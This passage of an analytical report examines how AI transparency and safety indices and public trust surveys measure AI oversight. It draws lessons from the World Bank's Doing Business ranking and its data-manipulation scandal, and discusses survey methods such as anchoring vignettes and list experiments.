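The European Union now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and Wan and colleagues deliberately aligned their indicators with the official template. They expect scores to rise in the next edition as a result. If that happens, much of the increase will be due to the law, and a company that publishes only because it must will look just as transparent as one that publishes voluntarily.

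### Points for effort

In the 2025 edition, a company's score also depended on the work it put into being scored. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the six that did not averaged 25. Wan and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to private information that companies can include in a report but outsiders can't find.

Companies that decline to write a report may also be more secretive in general. To check this, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that require a public artefact anyone could find, such as model weights or a change log. Companies with their own reports earned 4.6 of these six points on average and the others earned 3.5, a gap of about a quarter, compared with more than half on the full index. General secrecy therefore seems to explain part of the difference, and effort probably explains much of the rest, although six easy indicators are weak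 evidence for separating the two.

Companies' effort also raised their scores after the first round of scoring. The team sent each company its provisional scores and gave it a week to reply, and many of these exchanges grew into long email threads and meetings. Scores rose by 9.7 points on average during this stage, and AI21 Labs gained 19. For comparison, Google and Meta were 10 points apart in the final results.

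This pressure on the scorer is mostly healthy, because companies know their own documents and a researcher who has overlooked one should be corrected. But almost every company has a reason to report errors that lower its score and no reason to report errors that raise it, so the corrections push scores upwards. They also favour companies that can spare staff to request them. The main safeguard is that the team publishes the reports behind the scores, so outsiders can judge whether a disclosure deserved its point.

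Companies that tailor their disclosures to an index can still reveal useful information. Almost every disclosure in IBM's report follows the format of the examples that the index team supplied, as a company would do if it were seeking a high score. But IBM also said that its model had cost about $10 million and broke the sum down. Writer was the only other company to give a cost. The index also led some companies to disclose more about security. Of 16 companies that had promised the US government to protect their models from theft, 11 had published nothing about it by the end of 2024, according to an earlier study that Wan and colleagues cite. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described their measures, some of them for the first time and because of the index. The indicator does not assess whether these measures would prevent theft.

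Companies can also decline to take part. In 2024, 14 of the 19 developers the team contacted sent reports, but in 2025 only 7 of 23 did. One that declined said it was not an AI developer, another said its staff were too busy, and a third thought such transparency inappropriate for a company that sells to businesses. Among the companies the team did score, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all received scores between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a very high one. The results fit that explanation, but they could also reflect other similarities among the five companies, such as big policy departments and valuable technical secrets.

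### Does the index distort transparency?

Some critics thought the index rewarded the wrong things from the start. Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) published a detailed critique, *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, a week after the first edition appeared. Lambert understands transparency as openness in good faith, and wrote that the index instead defines it "in a way that suits technology companies".

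The current indicators give this some support. Releasing a model's weights, which lets outsiders study the model directly, earns one point. So does publishing terms of use, and every company in the 2025 edition earned that point. Many other indicators concern customers, usage policies and products. A research group that releases its weights, code and data but runs no commercial service has little to disclose under these.

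I have found no need to settle whose definition is right to see that the results partly answer the complaint.

In all three editions, the highest scorer had released its flagship model openly and the lowest had not. The 2025 edition gives a company credit for reproducible tests only if it publishes its code and prompts. Wan and colleagues distinguish openness from transparency, since Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all release their model weights but say little about how they built their models. Lambert was an outside reviewer of the 2025 indicators, so the team evidently took its critics seriously. The objection about weighting still stands, because releasing model weights earns the same credit as publishing a page of legal terms.

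### Points for cooperating with the scorer

Two indicators in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index reward companies for answering the index's survey and for endorsing the October 2025 superintelligence statement, which the institute organised. The index's grading sheet describes a broad coalition of signatories but does not name the organiser, although Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) had identified the institute. The statement calls for a ban until there is scientific agreement on safety and "strong public buy-in", according to the text in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

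Z.ai was the only company whose chief executive had signed. A few employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also signed, but none of those companies' leaders had. The institute argues that an endorsement publicly commits people to restraint and strengthens norms of caution, especially when it comes from a company's leader. This argument has some merit, because others can later hold a chief executive to what they signed.

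The two indicators are among ten in the domain on information sharing. Reviewers choose their own weights, so nobody outside the panel can calculate the effect on the grades. If a reviewer weighted all ten equally, each would count for a sixtieth of the overall score, and full credit on both instead of none would add 2 × 4.3 ÷ 60 = 0.14. That is far too little to displace any of the top three, but it could by itself explain why Z.ai, which answered the survey and whose chief executive signed the statement, is 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did neither.

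The survey affects scores more as a source of evidence. The institute rated whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on 29 items, giving 0 wherever it had no information. Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy, but its survey answers brought its average to 5.6, slightly above that of OpenAI, whose policy is public. Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing questions and got 0. A company can therefore gain credit both for answering the survey and for the information it provides.

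Giving companies credit for answering is defensible, because the institute publishes the answers and outsiders learn from them. Stanford's falling response rate also shows that companies need a reason to respond. Counting the endorsement is harder to defend, because a company could run excellent safety tests and still think a ban unwise, and signing requires little effort. Z.ai's chief executive signed, yet the company has no published safety framework and got an F for existential safety. The institute could remove most of the problem by publishing scores with and without these two indicators.

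### Reforms aimed at the Doing Business ranking

There is little evidence of how governments respond to AI indices, so the best guide is the World Bank's Doing Business report. From 2005 it ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company, and by the final edition the ranking covered 190 economies. Lawyers, accountants and officials estimated the steps, time and money that a standardised firm, usually in the country's largest business city, would need to register, get an electricity connection or enforce a contract.

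Governments took the World Bank's Doing Business ranking seriously. In 2012 Vladimir Putin ordered his government to move Russia from 120th place to 20th by 2018, and Russia reached 28th in the 2020 edition. Narendra Modi's government aimed for the top 50, and India rose from 142nd to 63rd in five years.

Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons have studied whether such pressure produces reform. *Politics by Number* (2015) examined the US State Department's annual report on human trafficking, which sorts countries into tiers. Countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime once the report covered them, and also when it placed them on a "watch list". With Rush Doshi, they studied Doing Business in *The Power of Ranking* (2019), which found that governments changed their regulations in response to the ranking and that some reorganised their bureaucracies to do better. India also began to rank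 its own states.

These are real changes in the law, but a law against trafficking doesn't show that police enforce it or that there are fewer victims. The US report also puts more pressure on governments than any AI index does, because a country in the lowest tier can lose American aid.

*How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (2015), by Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett, compared Doing Business's estimates of how long permits and licences take under the law with the times managers reported in surveys. The estimates predicted the reported times poorly. Within the same country, some firms got quick treatment while others waited for months. A government could therefore climb the Doing Business ranking by shortening a legal procedure that many firms never followed as written.

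Changes in method could also raise a country's rank. In 2018 Justin Sandefur and Divyanshi Wadhwa, of the Center for Global Development, concluded that India had risen mainly because the World Bank had changed how it calculated the scores. As with the transparency index, anyone comparing the published figures would have mistaken a new method for a change in behaviour.

### How Doing Business ended

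In August 2020 the World Bank suspended its Doing Business report after finding irregularities in the data. A review that December identified four affected countries: China in the 2018 edition, and Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition. China should have ranked 85th rather than 78th, and Azerbaijan 28th rather than 34th. The corrections moved Saudi Arabia by one place and left the Emirates' rank unchanged.

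The World Bank's board hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out what had happened. In a September 2021 report, the firm concluded that staff had changed China's data under pressure. Aides to the bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, had looked for ways to improve China's rank, and the bank's chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, and one of her advisers had pressed for specific changes. The bank was negotiating a capital increase at the time and needed China's support. The firm also found that staff had altered Saudi Arabia's data so that the country would replace Jordan at the top of the list of most improved countries.

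The World Bank closed Doing Business on the day it released the law firm's report. Georgieva, by then head of the International Monetary Fund, rejected the findings about her role. The fund's board reviewed them and decided that the evidence did not conclusively show she had acted improperly.

People inside the institution that produced the scores made the irregular changes, regardless of the state of regulation in China or Saudi Arabia, so Goodhart's law doesn't explain this failure. The bank had a conflict of interest because it lent to the governments it ranked, depended on some of them for capital, and sold them advice on how to improve. Makers of AI indices face smaller versions of this conflict whenever they need a company's cooperation, money or data. Users should therefore ask who pays for an index and who can change a score before publication.

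### What B-READY measures differently

The World Bank's replacement, Business Ready or B-READY, first appeared in October 2024 and covered 50 economies. It scores each of ten topics, from starting a business to insolvency, on three pillars: the quality of the regulations, the public services that help firms comply with them, and how efficiently the system works in practice. For much of the third pillar, the World Bank surveys actual firms instead of asking experts about a hypothetical one.

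B-READY also gives credit for rules that protect workers, consumers or the environment, whereas Doing Business mostly treated regulation as a burden. The World Bank publishes the scores by pillar and topic without combining them into one overall ranking, so presidents have a less obvious target to announce. It also publishes the detailed data so that others can recalculate the results.

In the first edition, the economies averaged about 66 out of 100 for their regulations but only about 50 for public services, a gap that a single score would have hidden. An AI index could likewise give one score for the laws on human oversight and another for how regulators apply them.

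Surveying firms makes cosmetic reform harder, because a government can rewrite a procedure in a week but can't easily change what thousands of managers say about their last permit. It also costs more and takes longer, and the answers come only from firms that are still in business, which have their own interests. A survey of AI developers could show how quickly a regulator answers their letters, but it would be a poor way to learn whether the regulator had stopped anything dangerous, because the developers it had overlooked would have the fewest complaints.

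## What surveys of trust in AI ask and find

The World Bank's B-READY surveys cover managers who have dealt with officials themselves. Most surveys about AI cover the general public, and few respondents have read an AI law or met an AI regulator. Pollsters ask them whether they trust AI systems, the companies that build them, and their government to regulate AI, and whether they think present laws are adequate. News reports often call all of this "trust in AI", although the same person can sensibly answer the four questions differently.

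### Four different questions

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a University of Melbourne and KPMG study, asked people in 47 countries about AI systems and current laws. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey, asked 5,119 American adults about companies and the government.

| What people judge | Wording | Answers |
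|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Gillespie and colleagues: "How willing are you to trust AI", followed by a particular use | 46% willing, 19% neither, 35% unwilling |
| Companies | Gottfried and colleagues: confidence in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly" | 8% a great deal or quite a bit, 25% some, 59% not too much or none |
| Government as regulator | Gottfried and colleagues: confidence in the US government "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence (AI) effectively" | 5% a great deal or quite a bit, 20% some, 67% not too much or none |
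| Present laws | Gillespie and colleagues: "There is adequate regulation of AI", and three similar statements | 43% agree, 19% neutral, 38% disagree |

People might trust a chatbot to translate a menu but not trust its maker with personal data. They might also trust the government but call the current law inadequate because parliament is still considering a better one. Only questions about the government and the law concern state oversight.

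Small changes in wording can also change what a survey measures. Gillespie and colleagues also asked about confidence in governments as organisations that "develop and use AI", not as regulators. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) likewise covers how people view their government's own use of AI. A government could regulate AI carefully but use it clumsily, so neither result should be treated as a measure of trust in regulation.

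Questions about companies vary just as much. The polling firm Ipsos asks whether people trust that companies using AI will protect their personal data, and 48 per cent across 30 countries said yes in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The question doesn't cover model safety, and a company could protect its customers' data and still release a dangerous model.

### The Melbourne and KPMG study

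Gillespie and colleagues surveyed 48,340 people online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, with just over 1,000 in each country. Respondents read a definition of AI, and the researchers then randomly assigned each to one of four topics: generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI in general. The trust scale had seven items on matters such as relying on a system's output and sharing information with it.

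The main finding is that 46 per cent of people are willing to trust AI. The researchers describe the other 54 per cent as "wary", but only 35 per cent said they were unwilling, and the remaining 19 per cent chose the neutral answer.

The average also depends on the choice of topics. Fifty-two per cent were willing to trust AI in healthcare, compared with 42 to 45 per cent for the other three topics. Without healthcare, the average would have been about 44 per cent. Healthcare may score higher because people trust doctors, not necessarily because they trust AI.

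The choice of countries matters more. In the 17 emerging economies, 57 per cent were willing to trust AI, and in the 30 advanced economies 39 per cent were. Every country counts about equally, so the global figure is roughly

(17 × 57 + 30 × 39) ÷ 47 ≈ 46.

If the survey had covered 30 emerging and 17 advanced economies, the same opinions would have averaged about 50 per cent. The 46 per cent is therefore an average of these 47 countries, not of the world's population, in which India counts for far more than Latvia.

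Seventy per cent of respondents said that AI regulation is needed, ranging from 48 per cent in India to 86 per cent in Finland. The researchers write that only 43 per cent consider current laws adequate, but even fewer, 38 per cent, disagreed, so opinion was more divided than their summary suggests. In advanced economies, 37 per cent of respondents called the laws adequate, compared with 55 per cent in emerging ones.

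The 43 per cent figure combines responses to four statements. Two are directly about regulation and law. The third is about governance processes, which could include a company's own, and the fourth is about whether there are enough safeguards for the respondent to feel comfortable. A person who feels comfortable with AI for another reason may agree with the fourth without having any opinion about the law.

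The team had also surveyed 17 of the countries in 2022. In those countries, the share of people willing to rely on AI systems fell from 52 to 43 per cent by the end of 2024, and the share who felt worried rose from 49 to 62 per cent. Yet the average rating of the adequacy of present laws stayed at 4.0 on a seven-point scale. This is good evidence that people distinguish between whether they trust AI and whether the laws are adequate, although those who consider the laws adequate also tend to trust AI more (a correlation of 0.67).

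KPMG has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells advice on AI governance. KPMG International, KPMG Australia and the university funded the study, partly through a research partnership called the Chair in Trust. Nicole Gillespie, who led the study, is the university's Chair of Trust. At least three KPMG managers sat on the advisory group. The researchers say they kept control of the conduct and reporting, and that the work was "conducted independently by the university research team".

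Nothing in the published method contradicts that statement. The sponsor's interests are most relevant to the questions about what would make people more willing to trust an AI system, since the options included staff training, monitoring and independent third-party assurance, all of which a firm like KPMG can sell. Nearly everyone agrees with such questions, because few people would trust a system less after learning that somebody monitors it. Third-party assurance came last of the eight options, at 74 per cent, whereas a sponsor steering the results would probably have wanted it to rank higher.

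### How much do Americans trust their government on AI?

Pollsters have asked Americans about the government's ability to regulate AI at least four times since 2024, and the answers depended heavily on how the question was worded.

| Survey | Date | Share expressing trust or confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, confidence to regulate effectively | August 2024 | 29% (7% without "some") |
| Pew, trust to regulate effectively | Spring 2025 | 44% |
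| Ipsos, trust to regulate responsibly | March–April 2025 | 31% |
| Pew, confidence to regulate effectively | February 2026 | 25% (5% without "some") |

The jump to 44 per cent in Pew's spring 2025 survey is much more likely to come from the different question and answer options than from a sharp improvement in opinion that then reversed. Pew's confidence question gave similar results before and after, and Ipsos got 31 per cent at about the same time. A journalist who compared Pew's 44 per cent with its 25 per cent the following year would report a fall of 19 points, while the matching questions show a fall of 4.

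Pew's 2026 figure is five times higher if "some" confidence counts as trust. Gottfried and colleagues avoid deciding whether to count it by reporting the 67 per cent who have little or no confidence.

Surveys about companies differ for the same reason. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) gives AI companies a net score of −14 for using AI responsibly, so the share of Americans who distrust them is 14 percentage points higher than the share who trust them. Pew's figures for US companies give a net score of 33 − 59 = −26 if "some" confidence counts as trust, and 8 − 59 = −51 if it doesn't. Both surveys find more distrust than trust, but their scores can't show whether trust in companies is rising or falling.

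Survey results on whether AI is regulated enough are closer than the headline figures suggest. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65 per cent of adult US citizens think the government has done "too little" to regulate AI, including 53 per cent of Republicans. In a 2025 survey by the Civic Health and Institutions Project, reported by Stanford HAI, 41 per cent said federal regulation would not go far enough, 27 per cent said it would go too far, and about a third chose "not sure". Among those with an opinion, 41 ÷ (41 + 27) = 60 per cent said it would not go far enough, which is close to Annenberg's result. The remaining gap could easily arise because Annenberg asked about past regulation and the other survey asked about future regulation.

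Gillespie and colleagues found a similar pattern in the United States, where 29 per cent of respondents called present safeguards adequate and 54 per cent disagreed. The three surveys used different methods, but all found that more Americans think there is too little regulation than think there is enough or too much, which makes this finding more reliable than any single percentage.

### Comparing countries

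Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025) reports that 54 per cent of people across 30 countries trust their government to regulate AI responsibly. The table shows Ipsos' results for some of these countries alongside the share of people in Gillespie and colleagues' study who consider current laws adequate.

| Country | Trust government to regulate AI | Consider present laws adequate |
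|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 81% | 52% |
| Chile | 67% | 43% |
| Colombia | 66% | 40% |
| India | 65% | 73% |
| Poland | 61% | 47% |
| Germany | 49% | 33% |
| Brazil | 48% | 54% |
| Britain | 39% | 33% |
| Hungary | 33% | 45% |
| Japan | 32% | 23% |
| United States | 31% | 29% |

Across the 26 countries in both surveys, the two measures correlate at 0.59. Japan and the United States are near the bottom of both lists, and Singapore and India are well above average on both. But Hungarians rate their laws much higher than their government, while Colombians do the opposite. These differences are reasonable if people take the questions literally, since the EU's AI Act applies in Hungary whatever its citizens think of their leaders.

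The results for Colombia are harder to reconcile. Two thirds of the Colombians in Ipsos' survey trusted their government to regulate AI, but at least half of those in Gillespie and colleagues' study had low confidence in the government to develop and use AI in the public interest. One survey asked about regulating AI and the other about developing and using it, which probably explains some of the gap. Differences between the samples may explain the rest, because each firm recruits its own respondents.

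Ipsos' results on this question don't include China, but Gillespie and colleagues found that 69 per cent of Chinese respondents considered current laws adequate. The figures were similar in India (73 per cent), Nigeria (70), Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (68 each) and Egypt (67). Brazil came next with 54. Finland, Japan and New Zealand were lowest, at 23 per cent each. These differences may reflect who answered, how they used the scale, what they knew and whether they felt free to answer honestly, as well as their opinions about AI law.

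### Who answers online surveys

An online sample can resemble the population fairly well in rich countries, where nearly everybody is online. In poorer countries, the people who join survey panels tend to be younger, richer, more urban and better educated than the population as a whole.

Gillespie and colleagues matched their samples to national statistics on age, gender and region, but not on education. As a result, 87 per cent of their Indian respondents had a university degree, as did 82 per cent in Egypt, 78 per cent in Nigeria and 76 per cent in China, far above the shares in those countries' adult populations. The samples in Egypt, Nigeria and China also included too many city dwellers, and in eight countries the researchers could not find enough people over 65.

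These gaps probably raise trust, because university graduates, young people and people with high incomes were all more likely to trust AI. The researchers therefore controlled for age and education, and the differences between countries remained, so education is unlikely to explain the whole gap between emerging and advanced economies.

The check can't fully correct for the unrepresentative samples, though. Only about 13 per cent of the Indian respondents, roughly 140 people, had no degree. They stand in for all Indian adults without a degree, who are the great majority, and because they belong to an online panel, they may differ from people of the same age and education who are not online. The check also did not cover income or urban residence. Stanford HAI repeats the warning about these samples, noting that the Nigerian results may overstate how much contact Nigerian workers have with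 AI.

Pew's American sample is a better basis for claims about a whole population. Pew recruits its panel at random, mostly by post, and interviews some people by telephone. Even so, the cumulative response rate was only 3 per cent after accounting for people who declined to join the panel or later left it. Weighting can correct for differences in age or education between people who respond and people who don't, but it can't fully correct for differences in how much they trust strangers who ask them questions.

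### Habits in using answer scales

People in different countries also use the same scale differently. Some tend to choose the extremes, others the middle, and some agree with whatever statement they read. In Japan, 27 per cent gave neutral answers when asked whether current laws are adequate, compared with 14 per cent in Australia.

The tendency to agree may explain an odd result in Gillespie and colleagues' study. In Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, a majority of respondents agreed with each of three statements: AI regulation is needed, present regulation is adequate, and there is too much of it. In the Emirates, 68 per cent considered regulation adequate and more than half considered it excessive, so at least 18 per cent must have agreed with both. Some of them may have meant that there is plenty of regulation, but others probably agreed regardless of what the statements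 said.

The researchers took several precautions. They had translators turn each questionnaire into the local language and other translators turn it back into English, and they removed people who failed attention checks. They also tested whether respondents answered related items consistently, using a statistic called Cronbach's alpha. If a scale has k items of similar spread whose average correlation with each other is r, then

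alpha = k × r ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r].

Seven items with an average correlation of 0.5 give an alpha of 3.5 ÷ 4 = 0.875. Gillespie and colleagues' scales scored between 0.81 and 0.96, which is good. But alpha measures reliability within a scale, and people who agree with everything raise it because their answers match. It can't show that a 5 means the same in Cairo as in Helsinki. The team also ran its two large pilot tests only in Britain, the United States and Australia, where it was least likely to find such problems.

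The best-known remedy is anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of invented cases that V-Dem also uses to correct for some experts rating more strictly than others. A survey on AI might describe a country where a regulator inspects hospitals' AI systems every year but cannot fine anyone, then ask people to rate oversight in that country and in their own on the same scale.

Suppose people in country A typically rate their own laws 5 out of 7 and the invented case 6, while people in country B rate their own laws 4 and the invented case 3. Country A's laws have the higher raw score, but people there consider them worse than the invented case, while people in B consider theirs better. The simplest correction recodes each person's rating of their own laws as 1 if it is below their rating of the case, 2 if it is equal and 3 if it is above. Using more invented cases allows finer distinctions.

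Gary King, Christopher Murray, Joshua Salomon and Ajay Tandon demonstrated the method in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004). They asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese reported having more say than the Mexicans, although Mexican voters had recently voted out a party that had governed for seven decades. The researchers also asked respondents to rate how much say invented people had, including a man who lacked clean drinking water, could not vote and suffered in silence. About 40 per cent of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below his. When the researchers used these ratings to adjust the answers, the Mexicans had more say than the Chinese.

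The method assumes that respondents apply the same standards to the invented case as to themselves, and that people in different countries understand the case in the same way. The second assumption is doubtful for AI regulation, since a yearly inspection might sound strict where inspectors are honest and worthless where they take bribes. Even a few vignettes would still help to show how much of the 50-point gap between India and Finland comes from differences in how people use the scale, and Gillespie and colleagues could add them at little cost.

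### Judging laws that people don't know

Vignettes do not help if respondents know nothing about the laws they are judging. In Gillespie and colleagues' study, 83 per cent of respondents knew of no law, regulation or government policy on AI in their own country. Awareness ranged from 5 per cent in the Czech Republic to 49 per cent in China.

Only 17 per cent of people knew of any rules, yet 43 per cent called the rules adequate. Even if everyone who knew of a rule was satisfied, at least 26 per cent of all respondents, or three fifths of those who approved, called the rules adequate without knowing of any. In the Czech Republic, where 36 per cent were satisfied, the share was at least 31 per cent. Most people who disapproved were no better informed. Some of them may have reasonably guessed that they would have heard of a good law.

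The EU countries provide another check, because the same AI Act applies in all of them. Among the 22 member states in the study, the share who considered present laws adequate ranged from 23 per cent in Finland to 52 per cent in Latvia. National laws and guidelines differ, but the Act can't explain a gap of 29 points. When the survey ended, the Act had been in force for only a few months, and its first prohibitions did not apply until February 2025.

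People who don't know the law probably rely on their general opinion of whoever is in charge. Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* found that people who viewed any of the three favourably were more likely to trust it to regulate AI. Probably few of them had compared the three sets of rules. Across 25 countries, a median of 53 per cent trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China.

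American opinion also shifted when the presidency changed party. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI fell from 70 to 61 per cent between August 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and February 2026, when Donald Trump was. Among Democrats, the share rose from 54 to 74 per cent. The two shifts partly cancelled out, so the national figure rose only from 62 to 67 per cent.

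Lack of confidence in companies moved the same way, falling from 60 to 53 per cent among Republicans and rising from 59 to 65 per cent among Democrats. A general reaction to the new government explains both shifts more simply than close attention to AI policy would, though policy did change between the two administrations and some people may have responded to that.

### When people hide their opinions

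In some countries, people may also avoid criticising the government because they fear the consequences. A promise of anonymity may not reassure them, especially online, where they can't know who will see their answers.

Researchers can use a list experiment to estimate how many people hide their opinions. They randomly divide respondents into two groups. The first group sees a list of three harmless statements, and each person reports only how many are true for them. The second group sees the same list with one sensitive statement added, such as "I support the government". Nobody has to reveal which statements they agree with. If the first group's average is 1.9 and the second group's is 2.5, the difference of 0.6 means that about 60 per cent agree with the sensitive statement.

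Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used this method in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024). When asked directly, more than 90 per cent of respondents expressed support for the Chinese Communist Party. In the list experiments, support was between 50 and 70 per cent. The researchers consider the lower estimates an upper limit, because some people may not have trusted the list format either.

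These numbers can't simply be subtracted from China's results on AI. Criticising AI regulation is much less risky than opposing the Party, so fewer people probably hide their views on it. China leads the United States by 40 points on whether current laws are adequate, so it would still be ahead if 20 per cent of its respondents had hidden their dissatisfaction. Fear also can't fully explain the high scores elsewhere, since India and Nigeria hold competitive elections and people there rated their laws even higher than people in China did.

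A list experiment about AI regulation would answer the question better than such guesses, but it would need a large sample. If the number of statements people report has a standard deviation of 0.9, a survey of 1,000 people split into two equal groups has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, compared with 3 for a direct question. Matching the direct question's precision would take about 13,000 respondents in each country.

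## The difference between being trusted and being trustworthy

A survey with a perfect sample and honest answers would still record only whom people trust. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in *What makes a Good Auditor?* that who deserves trust matters much more. Investors trusted Bernard Madoff with billions and lost the money, while parents who wrongly distrusted the measles vaccine put their children at risk. More trust would have hurt the investors and helped the parents, so O'Neill rejects the common goal of raising trust in general. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she says the proper aim is "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust".

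O'Neill also distinguishes attitudes from judgements. Pollsters ask about attitudes to whole categories, such as journalists or the government, and people can hold these attitudes without any evidence. A judgement concerns a particular person or promise. Someone may distrust "the government" on AI but have good reasons to trust the medicines agency that checks a diagnostic tool. Finding out who is trustworthy is harder than running a poll, because people who don't deserve trust have to hide that fact.

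The political scientist Russell Hardin reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), he argued that to trust someone is to believe that they have a reason to take your interests seriously, usually because they want to keep the relationship going. Citizens seldom know enough about officials to believe this, so in an earlier essay, *Do We Want Trust in Government?* (1999), he doubted that citizens could trust a government at all. At most, they can expect it to keep behaving as it has. By this standard, most survey answers about AI regulation barely count as trust, since most people know of no AI law in their country.

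O'Neill is more hopeful than Hardin that audits and similar checks can give ordinary people evidence they can use. But both would ask whether the regulator had earned a rise in trust before calling it a success.

### When trust and oversight don't match

Trust can be high or low whether oversight is good or bad. The table gives an invented but plausible case for each combination.

| | Good oversight | Bad oversight |
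|---|---|---|
| **High trust** | A regulator tests AI systems that read medical scans, publishes the results and has often caught faults. Patients know its record. | Nobody has ever inspected the AI system that decides welfare claims, and the ministry keeps its errors secret. People hear of no problems and assume there are none. |
| **Low trust** | A regulator finds that driverless taxis fail to recognise wheelchair users. It takes them off the road and publishes a report, and people wonder what else is wrong. | A regulator ignores complaints about AI hiring software until journalists show that it rejects older applicants. |

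A trust survey can tell a user which row a country is in, but not which column.

Good oversight can lower trust because it makes failures public. Suppose two countries each have ten dangerous faults in their AI systems every year. Country A's regulator finds eight, orders repairs and publishes the cases. Country B's regulator does the same for the one fault it finds. People in B are left with nine unrepaired faults, compared with two in A, but they read about one scandal instead of eight. A survey could easily find more trust in B, and perhaps more still if B's regulator kept its single case secret. Secrecy preserves trust only until somebody leaks the truth, which can take years.

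O'Neill observes that trust has generally fallen in polls over the same decades that governments made institutions more accountable. She attributes this partly to real misconduct and partly to accountability systems that give the public nothing it can use. Official reports are too technical for most readers, and simple rankings such as school league tables rest on doubtful assumptions. The timing doesn't prove that accountability lowered trust, since a lot else changed too. Exposure may also raise trust, if people who read about the taxis give the regulator credit for stopping them.

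### How much a survey result should change your mind

Suppose that half of all countries have effective AI oversight. Most people trust it in 70 per cent of those countries, and also in 60 per cent of the countries where it is ineffective. Out of 100 countries, 35 then have effective oversight and majority trust, and 30 have ineffective oversight and majority trust. If a survey finds majority trust in a country, the chance that its oversight is effective is

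35 ÷ (35 + 30) = 54 per cent.

Before the survey it was 50 per cent, so the result is almost worthless as evidence. The table repeats the calculation with other assumptions.

| Majority trust where oversight is effective | Majority trust where it is ineffective | Chance of effective oversight, given majority trust |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 54% |
| 95% | 90% | 51% |
| 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 50% | 60% | 45% |

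Only the ratio between the first two columns affects the result. Even very high trust is almost no evidence of good oversight if people are nearly as trusting where oversight is bad. In the last row, good regulators lose trust by exposing failures, so majority trust is weak evidence that oversight is ineffective. A trust survey's value as evidence therefore depends on whether the public can tell good oversight from bad.

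### Do people respond to quality or to labels?

Most experiments on this question test trust in AI systems, not in regulators. If anything, they probably overstate how well people can tell whether regulators deserve trust, because people can see a chatbot make mistakes but rarely see an inspector at work.

Certification labels can raise trust a lot. *Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with fictional AI systems, some of which carried a "trustworthy AI" label. In the largest, with 846 people in a sample meant to represent the British population, the label raised trust in a system's competence by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, and trust in its goodwill and integrity by about 1 point. The label raised trust about as much for a system that recommends music as for one that screens job applicants.

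The systems were otherwise identical, so the participants were responding only to the label. In another of the experiments, with 232 people, a label that also listed seven principles of trustworthy AI raised trust by a further 0.4 to 0.6 points, although it reported the same certification. People who had seen a certified system also trusted the competence of an uncertified one less, so a good system without a label might lose trust because a competitor has one.

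These effects may be smaller in real life. The British participants read that the other systems had *not* received a label, which probably made those systems look worse than if the text had not mentioned a label. The two smaller experiments used convenience samples recruited through social media and direct messages.

Another experiment found that quality assurance had no significant effect on trust. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine investing an inheritance of €100,000 through an online bank. Some got an AI adviser with no quality assurance. Others were told that TÜV, the German inspection body, had certified the adviser, or that a mathematical proof guaranteed it worked correctly. Average trust on a five-point scale was 3.16 without assurance, 3.06 with the certificate and 3.04 with the proof. The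 type of assurance explained 0.3 per cent of the variation in trust, and the amounts people invested did not differ significantly either.

The wording may explain why the two studies disagree. Tausch and colleagues told participants with the certified adviser that certification did not ensure the adviser worked correctly. De Almeida and colleagues told their British participants that a panel of experts had checked the labelled system against criteria for trustworthy AI. Familiarity with the certifier could also matter, because people interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) based their trust in AI labels mainly on the authority behind them and on their own experience. But TÜV is well known in Germany for inspecting cars, so an unfamiliar certifier is a less likely explanation.

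The result for the mathematical proof is more surprising. In a lecture published by the University of Cambridge, O'Neill says that people who have proofs or guarantees don't need to trust. But hardly any bank customers can check a proof about an AI system, or easily tell a real proof from an empty promise, so they still have to trust whoever checked it.

The experiment also gives a reason for caution about surveys that ask people what would win their trust. Most people in Gillespie and colleagues' study said that independent assurance would make them more willing to trust an AI system, but when Tausch and colleagues offered people a certified adviser, trust did not rise.

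Results mattered far more to the investors than certificates. At the end, the researchers told half of the participants that their adviser had gained 10 per cent a year for five years, and the other half that it had lost 3 per cent a year. Trust differed substantially between the two groups. But one investment result is poor evidence of an adviser's quality, and the researchers' text itself named the state of the market as one of the causes of the result. People who judged a regulator this way would blame a good one for an accident it couldn't have prevented, and praise a bad one after a lucky year.

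### When people can see the quality

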